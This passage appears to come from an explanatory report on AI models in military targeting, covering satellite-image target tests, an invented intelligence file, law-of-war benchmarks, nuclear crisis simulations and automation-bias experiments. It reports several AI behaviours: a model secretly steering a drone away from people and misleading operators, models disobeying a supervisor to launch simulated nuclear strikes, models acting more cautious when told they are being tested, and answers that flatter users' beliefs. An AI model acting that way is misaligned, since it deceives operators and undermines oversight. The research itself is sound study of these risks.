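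The limit of three targets also matters because a model that includes the school under this limit has ranked it among the most important places in the picture. A model that may list everything could include the school as a low priority. Precision would be 91% for a list of ten real military buildings and the school, but 67% for a list of two military buildings and the school. A model could therefore have high precision and still list the school as a target, which is the mistake that matters most.

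Some models may also have recognised the place. The strike had been in the news for months before the tests, and the training data of the newest models may include satellite pictures captioned as the school. A model that avoided the building because it was trained on those pictures might still mark an unfamiliar school beside an unfamiliar base. Recognising the school could also have caused models to refuse the task.

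*Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, a personal blog post by Penn, describes an informal test of five earlier models on a satellite image of the school. Penn judged that three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, might have made the same mistake of designating it as a target. In Penn's judgment, GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus would not have, and Qwen identified the exact site. One blogger's reading of a few answers is weak evidence about error rates, but Qwen's answer shows that a model can recognize the school.

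Photographs of places that never made the news would give a cleaner test. The researchers could pair each school that is next to a base with a barracks that looks like a school, and include enough sites to estimate the rates of both errors and correct marks.

### Refusing is not the same as telling a school from a barracks

A model that marks nothing has no false positives. It also finds no targets, so its clean record does not show that it can tell one building from another. Let r be the share of responses in which a model marks anything, and d the share of those responses that include the school. The published rate for the school is then

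r × d

Good discrimination lowers d, while refusals lower r.

NDTV reports that r was 92% for Opus 5.5 in the satellite test. Dividing 69% by 92% puts d at about 75%, so when the model marked anything, it marked the school about three times out of four. This estimate is rough because no whole number of trials out of 32 rounds to 92%, so the 92% must come from a different or larger set of responses.

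For the other models that marked the school, the published rate is a minimum for d, because r cannot exceed 100%. Sonnet 5.5 marked the school in at least 41% of the responses in which it marked anything, and if it refused often, its d could be as high as Opus 5.5's. Its drone scores can't be used to estimate r for the satellite images, because it was clearly more likely to mark something on those images. It marked the school in 41% of satellite trials but marked anything in only 36% of drone responses.

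OpenAI's zeros are even harder to interpret, and they are poor evidence that its models recognised a school. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that under normal conditions the company's models mostly returned empty lists or refused. If, for example, a model marked anything in only 2 of its 32 satellite trials and left the school out both times, d could be anywhere from zero to about 84%. Refusals in the study were also often unstable, and under other test conditions OpenAI's three models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials.

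If a model openly refuses a request, the analyst knows to look elsewhere. But an empty list could mean either that the model refused or that it found nothing, and an analyst who assumes it found nothing could miss a launcher. The confusion would be worse in a check for civilians. If a model left people out of its results because the request seemed likely to lead to a strike, an officer could conclude that the area was clear.

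Gemini 4 Carbon did something similar in the battlefield survey. According to Albeu, it noticed after several rounds what happened following its reports. In the version where it controlled the drone, it then deliberately sent the drone only to places without people. This spared the simulated people, but it would have misled an operator who did not know the reason about what was on the battlefield.

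#### Changes between model generations

Willingness to mark targets can change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. Opus 4.5 therefore had very few opportunities to mark the school, regardless of how well it could recognise one.

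Vals AI links the rise among Anthropic's models to the company's new constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how Claude should behave. It no longer emphasises peacefulness, as the earlier version did. The timing fits, but Anthropic changed much else between these models. A newer model may also find more to mark because it is better at making out buildings in satellite photographs. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the new constitution's effect.

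If such a model is used in targeting, an update can change the number of false positives even when the model's ability to interpret pictures stays the same. If d stayed at 75% while r rose from 6% to 92%, the share of responses marking the school would rise from about 5% to 69%, and error rates measured on the old version would be of little use.

### What the study did not test

The researchers compared the models with one another, not with human analysts. People given only the photographs and the same request might also have marked the school, and the US military did strike it. Without a human comparison group, the test cannot show whether 69% is worse than a trained analyst's result, though analysts are supposed to notice details such as children in a playground.

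Vals AI also tested the public versions of commercial models. The researchers could not obtain the Pentagon's versions, which are tailored for government use. Those versions might refuse less often, which would raise r. Fine-tuning on military imagery could lower d, but it might help little with images of schools if the added images were mostly of launchers and ships.

The models had only the image, whereas a real analyst could look for more evidence about the building. Extra information can also be misleading. An old record describing the building as part of the base, for example, would have been further evidence for marking it.

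Jaff and Ozerov call their work a simplified experiment. It left out legal review, existing targeting procedures and human oversight, so the results show what a model might pass on to the next step before anyone has had a chance to reject it.

At the time of the study, general-purpose models were too slow for live targeting and too large for the computers aboard drones. Jaff and Ozerov were more concerned that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield video and then train small detectors on the labels. Such a detector could reproduce the larger model's errors. If the labels included ambulances among the targets, the detector would learn to mark ambulances, and a test against the same labels would count those marks as correct. The distinction between foundation models and purpose-built detectors would also become less clear, because the detector would be trained on targets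 labeled by a model that was itself trained mainly on commercial data.

### Detection, tracking and location

Drone-Bench, a set of tasks from the testing company Andon Labs, covers other skills that matter for images taken from above. Anthropic's *project pilot* describes results for 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did best at detecting and following objects, and worst at localisation (generally, working out where something is) and reconstruction (generally, building a 3D model of a place from images). Newer models did better on every task. By mid-2026, scores on four of the five tasks were close to 100% of a reference baseline, while reconstruction had reached about 47%.

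Vals AI describes Andon Labs' work as showing that models are increasingly able to write software that lets drones follow a target. A high score on such a test is evidence of good programming but gives little indication of whether the target is lawful, since software that keeps a moving vehicle in view works equally well on a tank and an ambulance.

The fast progress on four of the tasks matters for false positives because, as models get better at finding and following objects, a larger share of their errors will come from misjudging what the objects are. Fewer errors will come from missed objects or misplaced boxes. But progress may stay uneven, as it was in the radar tests by Jiang and colleagues.

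### The companies' replies

Vals AI sent its findings to the developers on 1 November and delayed publication for two weeks, according to CNews. One company, which Vals AI did not name, called the problem one of the most serious gaps in its protections.

Anthropic spokesperson Eduardo Maia Silva told TechCrunch that the results were not acceptable. He said the examples were "very clearly against our rules" and that the company had banned users for such behaviour and would keep doing so. He added that even in authorised settings, current AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic also told Bloomberg that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. It said it had started work on more safeguards before the study appeared.

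OpenAI told Bloomberg that it bans the use of its public models to facilitate violence or for unapproved national security purposes, including the scenarios in the study, and suspends accounts that break its rules. It is preparing updates to how its models handle drones and drone software. Google said its models were not designed for these purposes and that it bans their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. A Pentagon official said the department does not comment on outside reports but is committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

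The companies' answers mainly address customers' misuse of their public products. That is a reasonable response to a study of willingness, and Vals AI had itself asked for stronger safeguards. But a safeguard that made Opus 5.5 refuse every such request would cut its rate for the school to zero without helping it tell a school from a barracks. Users of a government version without that safeguard would still face the same errors.

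## How language models handle intelligence reports and command decisions

Much of a language model's work in targeting is reading and writing text rather than analysing images. An officer asks about a place, and software finds the relevant documents, summarises them, deals with contradictions between them, ranks the place against others and drafts a paragraph for the commander. The US military has not made public how it divides these tasks between models, other programs and people. Mistakes in this work can be harder to notice than an ambulance wrongly marked as a target in an image, because they appear in well-written prose.

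### An invented target file

Suppose an armed group is active around a farming town, and an officer is interested in a refrigerated warehouse at the edge of the town. Five documents are about the building.

| Document | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target database entry | 2016 | "Cold store, possibly used for rocket storage" |
| 2. Regional summary | 2019 | Lists the cold store as a rocket site, repeating the 2016 entry without citing it |
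| 3. Informant report | March 2026 | A diesel seller has heard that fighters keep "long pipes" in the cold store, but has never been inside |
| 4. Partner country's report | April 2026 | "A local trader" reports weapons in the cold store; he is the same diesel seller |
| 5. Lease notice | May 2026 | A fruit growers' cooperative rents "Plot 9, Canal Road", the cold store's address |

The officer types: "Summarise the evidence that the cold store is an active rocket depot."

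The first four documents rely on only two sources, the 2016 entry and the diesel seller. The lease doesn't rule out rockets, since fighters can hide them in a building that someone else rents. A fair summary would be that an old record and one man's hearsay point to rockets, and that a fruit cooperative now rents the building.

### Finding the documents

A current model can easily read five short documents, but retrieval software first has to find them among the millions that a military holds. The software usually cuts documents into passages and looks for the ones that best match the question. It can match them by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when passages have similar meanings. The model then reads only the best matches.

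In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 search systems on 415 public reports about armed conflict, sanctions, disinformation and similar subjects. They split the reports into about 55,000 passages and had a model write 5,525 questions and answers from them. Each system returned a passage from the right report in its first ten results for at least 93% of questions. Finding all the relevant passages was harder. The best system's first ten results contained 89% of the passages cited in the reference answers, and a plain keyword search found only 78% for questions about risks.

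Each of those questions needed one or two passages. If a search had an 89% chance of finding each of five documents, independently of the others, it would find all five only 56% of the time.

A real search can also be harder than the test, because the model wrote the test questions from the passages and the questions often shared distinctive names with them. Solopova and colleagues think these names help explain why keyword search did as well as newer methods. The lease notice has no such overlap with the officer's question, since it mentions neither a cold store nor rockets. Documents about a building's ordinary use will often share few terms with a search about its military use, so the search is most likely to miss evidence that the building is not a military target.

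Content filters can also remove documents. Solopova and colleagues ran their own model to write the questions partly because commercial services often wrongly refused geopolitical and humanitarian material. Government versions may have looser filters. A search can't find a record in a database it isn't connected to, which was part of the problem in the Minab strike.

In the example, the search returns the first four documents and misses the lease.

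### Summarising them

A summary has to leave things out, and a language model can easily drop short words that express doubt. It can shorten "possibly used for rocket storage", written in 2016, to "used for rocket storage". If it also drops the date, a ten-year-old suspicion looks current. A model can also add details. If it changes the diesel seller's "long pipes" to "rocket tubes", the file appears to contain an observation that nobody made.

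Solopova and colleagues gave six models the correct passages, so that a bad search could not cause errors, and asked them 250 questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave answers with at least minor flaws to 28% of factual questions, 47% of questions that required an inference and 70% of questions about risks. About 9% of its answers contained serious fabrications, and about 7% were badly wrong or incomplete.

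All six were fairly old models that anyone can download, so the best models of December 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. The 70% figure is also uncertain, because the sample followed the benchmark's overall mix of questions and so included only about ten on risks. The rise from factual questions to inferences is based on more answers and is more relevant to targeting. A question about the contents of the 2016 entry is factual, but an officer needs to know what the cold store is used for now and would have to infer it, because no document in the file states it directly.

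Some evidence about lost qualifiers comes from medical videos. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined what happened to hedges, words that weaken a claim, when transcripts of Japanese medical videos were shortened. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones did not show the same decline. Medical videos differ greatly from intelligence files, but an informant's speech is more like a video transcript than a database entry. If the pattern carries over, the diesel seller's "I heard" would be more likely to disappear than the formal "possibly".

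The summary of the file now reads: "The cold store is used for rocket storage. Fighters keep rocket tubes there."

### Reconciling conflicting reports

The search missed the lease, so the model detects no conflict in this file. If the search had found it, the model would have had to weigh recent civilian use against older, weaker signs of military use.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models handled conflicting reports badly. It tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 anonymised scenarios from armed conflicts since 1945. Each model wrote a military plan, and three models graded it from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The researchers then replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Replacing 40% of the facts lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the best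 model in the test, from 0.84 to 0.48. Deleting 40% of the sentences lowered it only to 0.74, though deleting 60% lowered it to 0.52.

According to Li and colleagues, when information conflicted, the models tended to follow one version arbitrarily and ignore the other, without assessing the sources or becoming more cautious. When information was missing, they relied on whatever was left. If the terrain and the positions of civilians were missing but the troop numbers were not, a model might compare only the troop numbers.

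The fall in scores does not show that people would have coped better, because no officers took the test and an experienced officer who received false reports would also plan worse. The grading may also have penalised sensible caution, since a model that recommended waiting for better information would have proposed fewer targets and troop movements that could earn points. But ignoring a contradiction is a problem in targeting whichever version the model uses, because the reader never learns that the contradiction existed.

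The model can also overstate agreement by counting the same source more than once. Suppose the odds that the cold store holds rockets are 1 to 10 before anyone reads the file, and that each independent source is three times as likely to report rockets if they are there as if they aren't. If the four documents come from only two sources, they raise the odds to 9 to 10, a probability of about 47%. A model that treats them as four sources multiplies by 3 four times and gets odds of 81 to 10, a probability of about 89%.

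Software can easily detect exact copies. About 2.8% of the passages in *GeopoliticalQA* were exact copies, but the researchers did not remove near-copies such as reissued reports. The overlap with the partner country's report is even harder to detect, because that report describes the diesel seller in different words. An analyst might call the partner and ask who the "local trader" is, whereas a model would have to flag the possible overlap and recommend that someone call. Neither benchmark tested whether models detect that reports share a source.

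With four documents apparently in agreement, the draft becomes: "Four reports between 2016 and 2026 identify the cold store as a rocket storage site."

### Ranking and confidence

A site's position on a target list usually depends on its presumed importance and how sure the staff are of what it is. Like a detector's scores, a model's stated confidence helps with this ranking only if it is calibrated, and militaries often lack the records needed to check calibration. A phrase such as "high confidence" is even harder to check because it has no fixed meaning unless the staff define it.

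Asking the same question several times is an easier check. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every question to eight models five times, with the options in random order each time. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If target rankings vary as much, a building's place on a list could depend partly on which run the officer saw.

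Stable answers can still be wrong. If a model reads the same four documents five times, it may call the cold store a rocket depot every time because the documents don't include the lease. The five answers don't count as five separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, getting that answer in seven runs out of ten doesn't establish a 70% chance that the building holds rockets.

In the example, the cold store gets "high confidence" and third place on a list of 60.

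### Drafting the justification

The officer asked for "the evidence that the cold store is an active rocket depot," which assumed the conclusion and encouraged a one-sided answer. A model can give such an answer without writing anything false. Asking "What is the building on Plot 9 used for, and how recent is the evidence?" might have led to a different search and a different summary.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, cites earlier findings that models adjust their answers to what users believe and that their explanations can omit cues that affected the answer. A clear justification may therefore not show how the model arrived at the ranking. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests that the most capable models may reach less stable conclusions when an analyst frames the same problem in different reasonable ways. If so, a military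 that chose the model with the best test scores might get one that is better at arguing for whatever the officer already thinks.

The commander reads: "Multiple independent reports confirm that the cold store is an active rocket depot. We have identified no civilian use." The second sentence is true of the four documents the model read, but it presents the lack of evidence in them as a finding about the building. The paragraph also omits the "possibly" in the 2016 entry and gives a commander no reason to ask about it.

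A good model might avoid all these errors, and the example does not show how often they occur together. Much depends on what the software passes to the model that writes the justification. If that model receives only the summary, it can't restore a word that the summary dropped, but with the original documents as well, it has another chance to detect that the entry is from 2016 and that the diesel seller never went inside.

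### Tests on the law of war

Under Article 52(3), a normally civilian building is presumed to be civilian when there is doubt about its use. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 519 multiple-choice questions to test whether models know rules of this kind. Models drafted the questions from passages in US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and people checked them.

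Of 21 models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, both now old, scored highest, at about 95%. The much smaller Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81%. Even the stronger models scored lower on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. Some refused to answer, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

Many of the questions behind a score of 95% have little to do with targeting decisions. One is about how an ethics official should respond to a request about a senior officer's financial disclosure. Another is about which rule applies to an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. Few models would choose one of its wrong answers, that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. The question also gives the expected number of deaths, which a real staff would have to estimate. A model could answer every question about doubt correctly and still fail to recognize the doubt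 in the cold-store file.

*WARBENCH* comes closer to testing how models apply the law, because it had them write plans for situations with legal problems, such as a military target beside a protected building. The table shows how often six of the nine models named an applicable legal limit and how often they made a lawful choice.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal limits named | Lawful choices |
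|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Across all models, 38% of violations involved disproportionate force, 27% were attacks on protected sites and 19% were indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Models that named more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a legal problem rather than from noticing it and going ahead anyway. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a stronger model could be better at both naming the limits and obeying them. If they are right, a summary that leaves out signs of civilian use is especially dangerous, because it removes the information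 the model would need to notice the legal problem.

Asking models to reason at length first raised the share of lawful choices by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that had this option. Compressing small models to run faster on a laptop had a much larger negative effect, cutting Llama 3.2 3B's already low score from 31% to 7.5%.

The best models' scores are reported more precisely than the grading justifies, so the differences between them are uncertain. The three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. They followed checklists written by military lawyers, and a majority decided each legal question. In a comparison with human experts on 27 cases, the two best graders were wrong about 7% of the time. That error rate is nearly as high as the 8% of Opus 4.6's choices that were graded as wrong. A majority vote would correct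 some grading errors, but fewer if the graders make the same mistakes.

The commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict and none based on wars in the former Soviet Union, even though the researchers had removed country names. The models may have recognised the conflict from other details. If so, they may sometimes have been recalling what happened in a war instead of working out what to do.

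In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models act as governments in 90 simulated conflicts and counted their attacks on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. GPT-4o also attacked civilian objects. The models accepted more simulated harm to civilians as the crises went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models picked actions from a fixed catalogue, so these results show more about which attacks they would choose than about whether they could tell a civilian building from a military one. Drinkall presents the results as a demonstration of the method, not a prediction of how adapted military systems would behave.

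### Crisis simulations

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, act as the leaders of eight invented nations that could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first to a statistically significant degree. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

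Most of these studies lack a human comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, gave models and 214 national security experts the same fictional US-China crisis, which had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write that the models' responses could be more aggressive. Changes to the scenario also affected the models' choices. A third study from 2024, by a different Shrivastava from the author of the thermal-image test, found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

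All the models in those studies are long out of date. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one without notifying the opponent.

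At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The most peaceful action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond an explicit threat of strategic attack. The number of games is small, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

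GPT-5.2 also reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war.

A caveat that officers read in a model's output may not have affected its recommendation. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A model could likewise state in its output that the cold-store record is ten years old and still rank the building as if the record were new.

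#### Later work

Jensen and colleagues used real countries and single questions instead of long games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The country a model was advising affected the rate more than adding sentences about an existential threat and a nuclear option. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

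Game length could account for a large part of the gap between under 2% of answers and 95% of games, because each game gives the models many opportunities to choose a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may come from the models involved, the role-play, or the way each side responded to the other's escalation.

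Chupilkin tested how willing newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were to start a war. Each of 20 models rated its willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, in which the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were each either high or low. In half the trials, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model.

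The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

### What simulated choices show about targeting

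None of these experiments measured false positives. The simulations supplied the facts, so a model given "civilian victims: high" did not have to work out whether anyone lived in the building. How readily a model recommends attacks is separate from how accurately it identifies targets, and even a very restrained model could mistake a cold-storage warehouse for a rocket depot.

The role-play also makes the choices hard to interpret. Payne gave the leaders personalities, such as a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios told the model that an opportunity might not come again. A model that acts recklessly as an invented premier may just be playing the part. Fixed lists of options can also leave out sensible answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, though reviewers could match most of the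 alternatives the models proposed to an existing option.

The experiments are more informative about what can change a model's answer when the facts stay the same. Repeating a question, rewording it or mentioning a test changed the answers, and a deadline probably did too. An officer who asks a model to rank targets also has to choose how to word the request, often with little time. At least some of these factors probably affect target rankings, but the size of the effect cannot be estimated from a game about nuclear war.

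Given Chupilkin's result, a targeting model that can tell it is being tested for good behaviour may look more cautious in testing than it will be in use. The experiment used an unusually blunt cue, so subtler cues may have a smaller effect.

### The case for models in staff work

Supporters want to use these tools for the reading and drafting that slow a headquarters down. Drinkall, who is mainly concerned with the risks, summarises their argument that models could speed up decisions, give commanders a fuller picture and reduce the workload of tired staff. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said AI could improve the "quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project whose contractors include Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, is meant to read large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test plans in automated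 wargames.

Some of the results above support this view. Search systems found the right report for at least 93% of questions in a collection that few analysts would have time to read. The best model in *WARBENCH* made lawful choices 92% of the time, and nobody has shown that a hurried staff officer would do better on the same scenarios. The fair comparison for the cold-store file is with an analyst who has an hour and must also check forty other buildings. That analyst might open the database entry and the latest informant report and not think to look for a lease.

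A model could search for the building's address, list every document with its date and source, and flag that the 2019 summary uses the same wording as the 2016 entry. An officer could check each of those claims by opening the documents. A finished paragraph is much harder to check because it doesn't show which documents are missing. How much the model helps staff therefore depends heavily on whether they use it to find and question evidence or to write the conclusion.

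Simulations could also help planners. Payne argues that models can play thousands of crises that would be far too expensive to run with people, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning differs from people's. Jensen and colleagues say models might help support wargames, but that each complete system needs its own tests because its instructions, documents and tools can change how the model behaves.

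These studies tested models working alone, so they cannot show how much a model helps a staff. Measuring that would require a trial in which some teams work with a model and others without one, on files where the correct answer is known. Each team's time would be easy to measure, but the number of teams that found the lease would be more useful for assessing false positives.

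## Whether human review catches the errors

The commander who reads that the cold store is "an active rocket depot" can still refuse to approve the strike. Officials point to this step when they say that people, not software, decide what to attack. The step stops a false positive only if someone notices that one entry is wrong when most of the others look right. That person needs information from outside the system, time, skill, and the authority to stop the strike.

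### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the commander passes the file to a careful reviewer, who opens all four documents behind the paragraph. She notices the word "possibly" in the 2016 entry and sees that the diesel seller never went inside. She still doesn't find the fruit growers' lease, because the search missed it and nothing in the file shows that a document is missing. To find it, she would have to search for the address herself or call someone who knows the town.

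*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) lists five things that meaningful human judgment requires: access to the basis of a recommendation, information about its uncertainty, enough time to assess it, authority to refuse it, and a record of who reviewed what. The cold-store reviewer could have all five and still approve the strike. The recommendation is based on the same four documents, so access to them lets her check whether the paragraph matches its sources, but not whether the sources represent the building fairly.

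Looking elsewhere also takes longer. A reviewer can compare a paragraph with four short documents in ten minutes, but another drone pass or a reply from the partner country might take hours. A reviewer short of time will probably do only the quick check, although the slower one could have turned up the lease.

The reviewer needs to know both the place, such as what a working cold store looks like at harvest time, and how the software fails. People usually learn how software fails from their own mistakes, but mistakes in targeting often go undiscovered.

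An officer's authority to refuse a target can weaken even if nobody takes it away, because the officer has to give reasons for refusing, and the software has supplied a page of reasons for attacking and none for waiting. Colleagues will know if the officer refuses to strike a cold store and rockets are later launched from it, but they may not find out if the officer approves the strike and the building held only apples.

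### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. People may then act on wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared, as when a reviewer assumes a street is empty because the software flagged no civilians. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

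*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

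People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people with no knowledge of AI distrust it, while people with a little overestimate how well they understand it.

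These figures count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than mistakes. Relying on it was often reasonable, because in the practice rounds people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing.

#### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier study (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The comparison below covers the five easier rounds, in which people could work out the right answer from the picture.

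| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but testing made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the results, though they say they can't prove it.

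Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft and so needed advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In the same analysis, people's background in AI made no significant difference, which gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

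The way the researchers counted rounds may explain why both groups seem to have ignored good advice almost half the time in the last row. The researchers write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would give (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count included rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would appear in the table as having rejected correct advice.

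The same problem would make the figures for wrong advice too low, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with. If half of the 516 rounds had wrong advice, and the cadets' first answer was right in 77% of those rounds, they had about 199 chances to abandon a correct answer and did so 20 times, or about 10%. A similar estimate for the civilians gives about 35%. These estimates are rough, but they come closer to what matters in a review, which is how often someone who has correctly judged a building to be civilian changes that judgment when the software disagrees.

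#### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants deferred to a robot much more often. The researchers told them that they were controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

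When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Human-like behaviour added little to the robot's influence. Participants still reversed their identification 65% of the time when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box, which is closer to military software.

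People's confidence rose by about 16 percentage points when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement. An officer who feels surer after the software confirms a suspicion may likewise have gained no useful information.

Participants given random advice were less willing to abandon a judgment that the target was civilian than a judgment that it was an enemy, which is mildly reassuring about false positives.

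Changing one's mind was not always foolish. If a person is right with probability a and a machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

m(1 − a) / (m(1 − a) + a(1 − m))

If a person is right 72% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time, the machine would be right in 78% of their disagreements, so following it would make sense. A machine that answered at random would be right in only 28%. The participants received no feedback, so they had little way to tell which kind of machine they had. A reviewer has the same problem if she doesn't know how accurate a model is on buildings like the one she is reviewing.

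Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and their participants were not soldiers chosen for the work. But as in the cold-store review, participants could not go back and look at independent evidence.

#### How far the results carry over

In both of these experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the machine's. A reviewer in a targeting cell normally sees the proposed target first, which probably makes independent judgment harder. An older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), came closer to that order. Participants were asked to pick out the terrorist from the results of a fictional scan. Almost nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did when the researchers said that an AI had identified C. Several explained their choice by saying that an AI could not be wrong.

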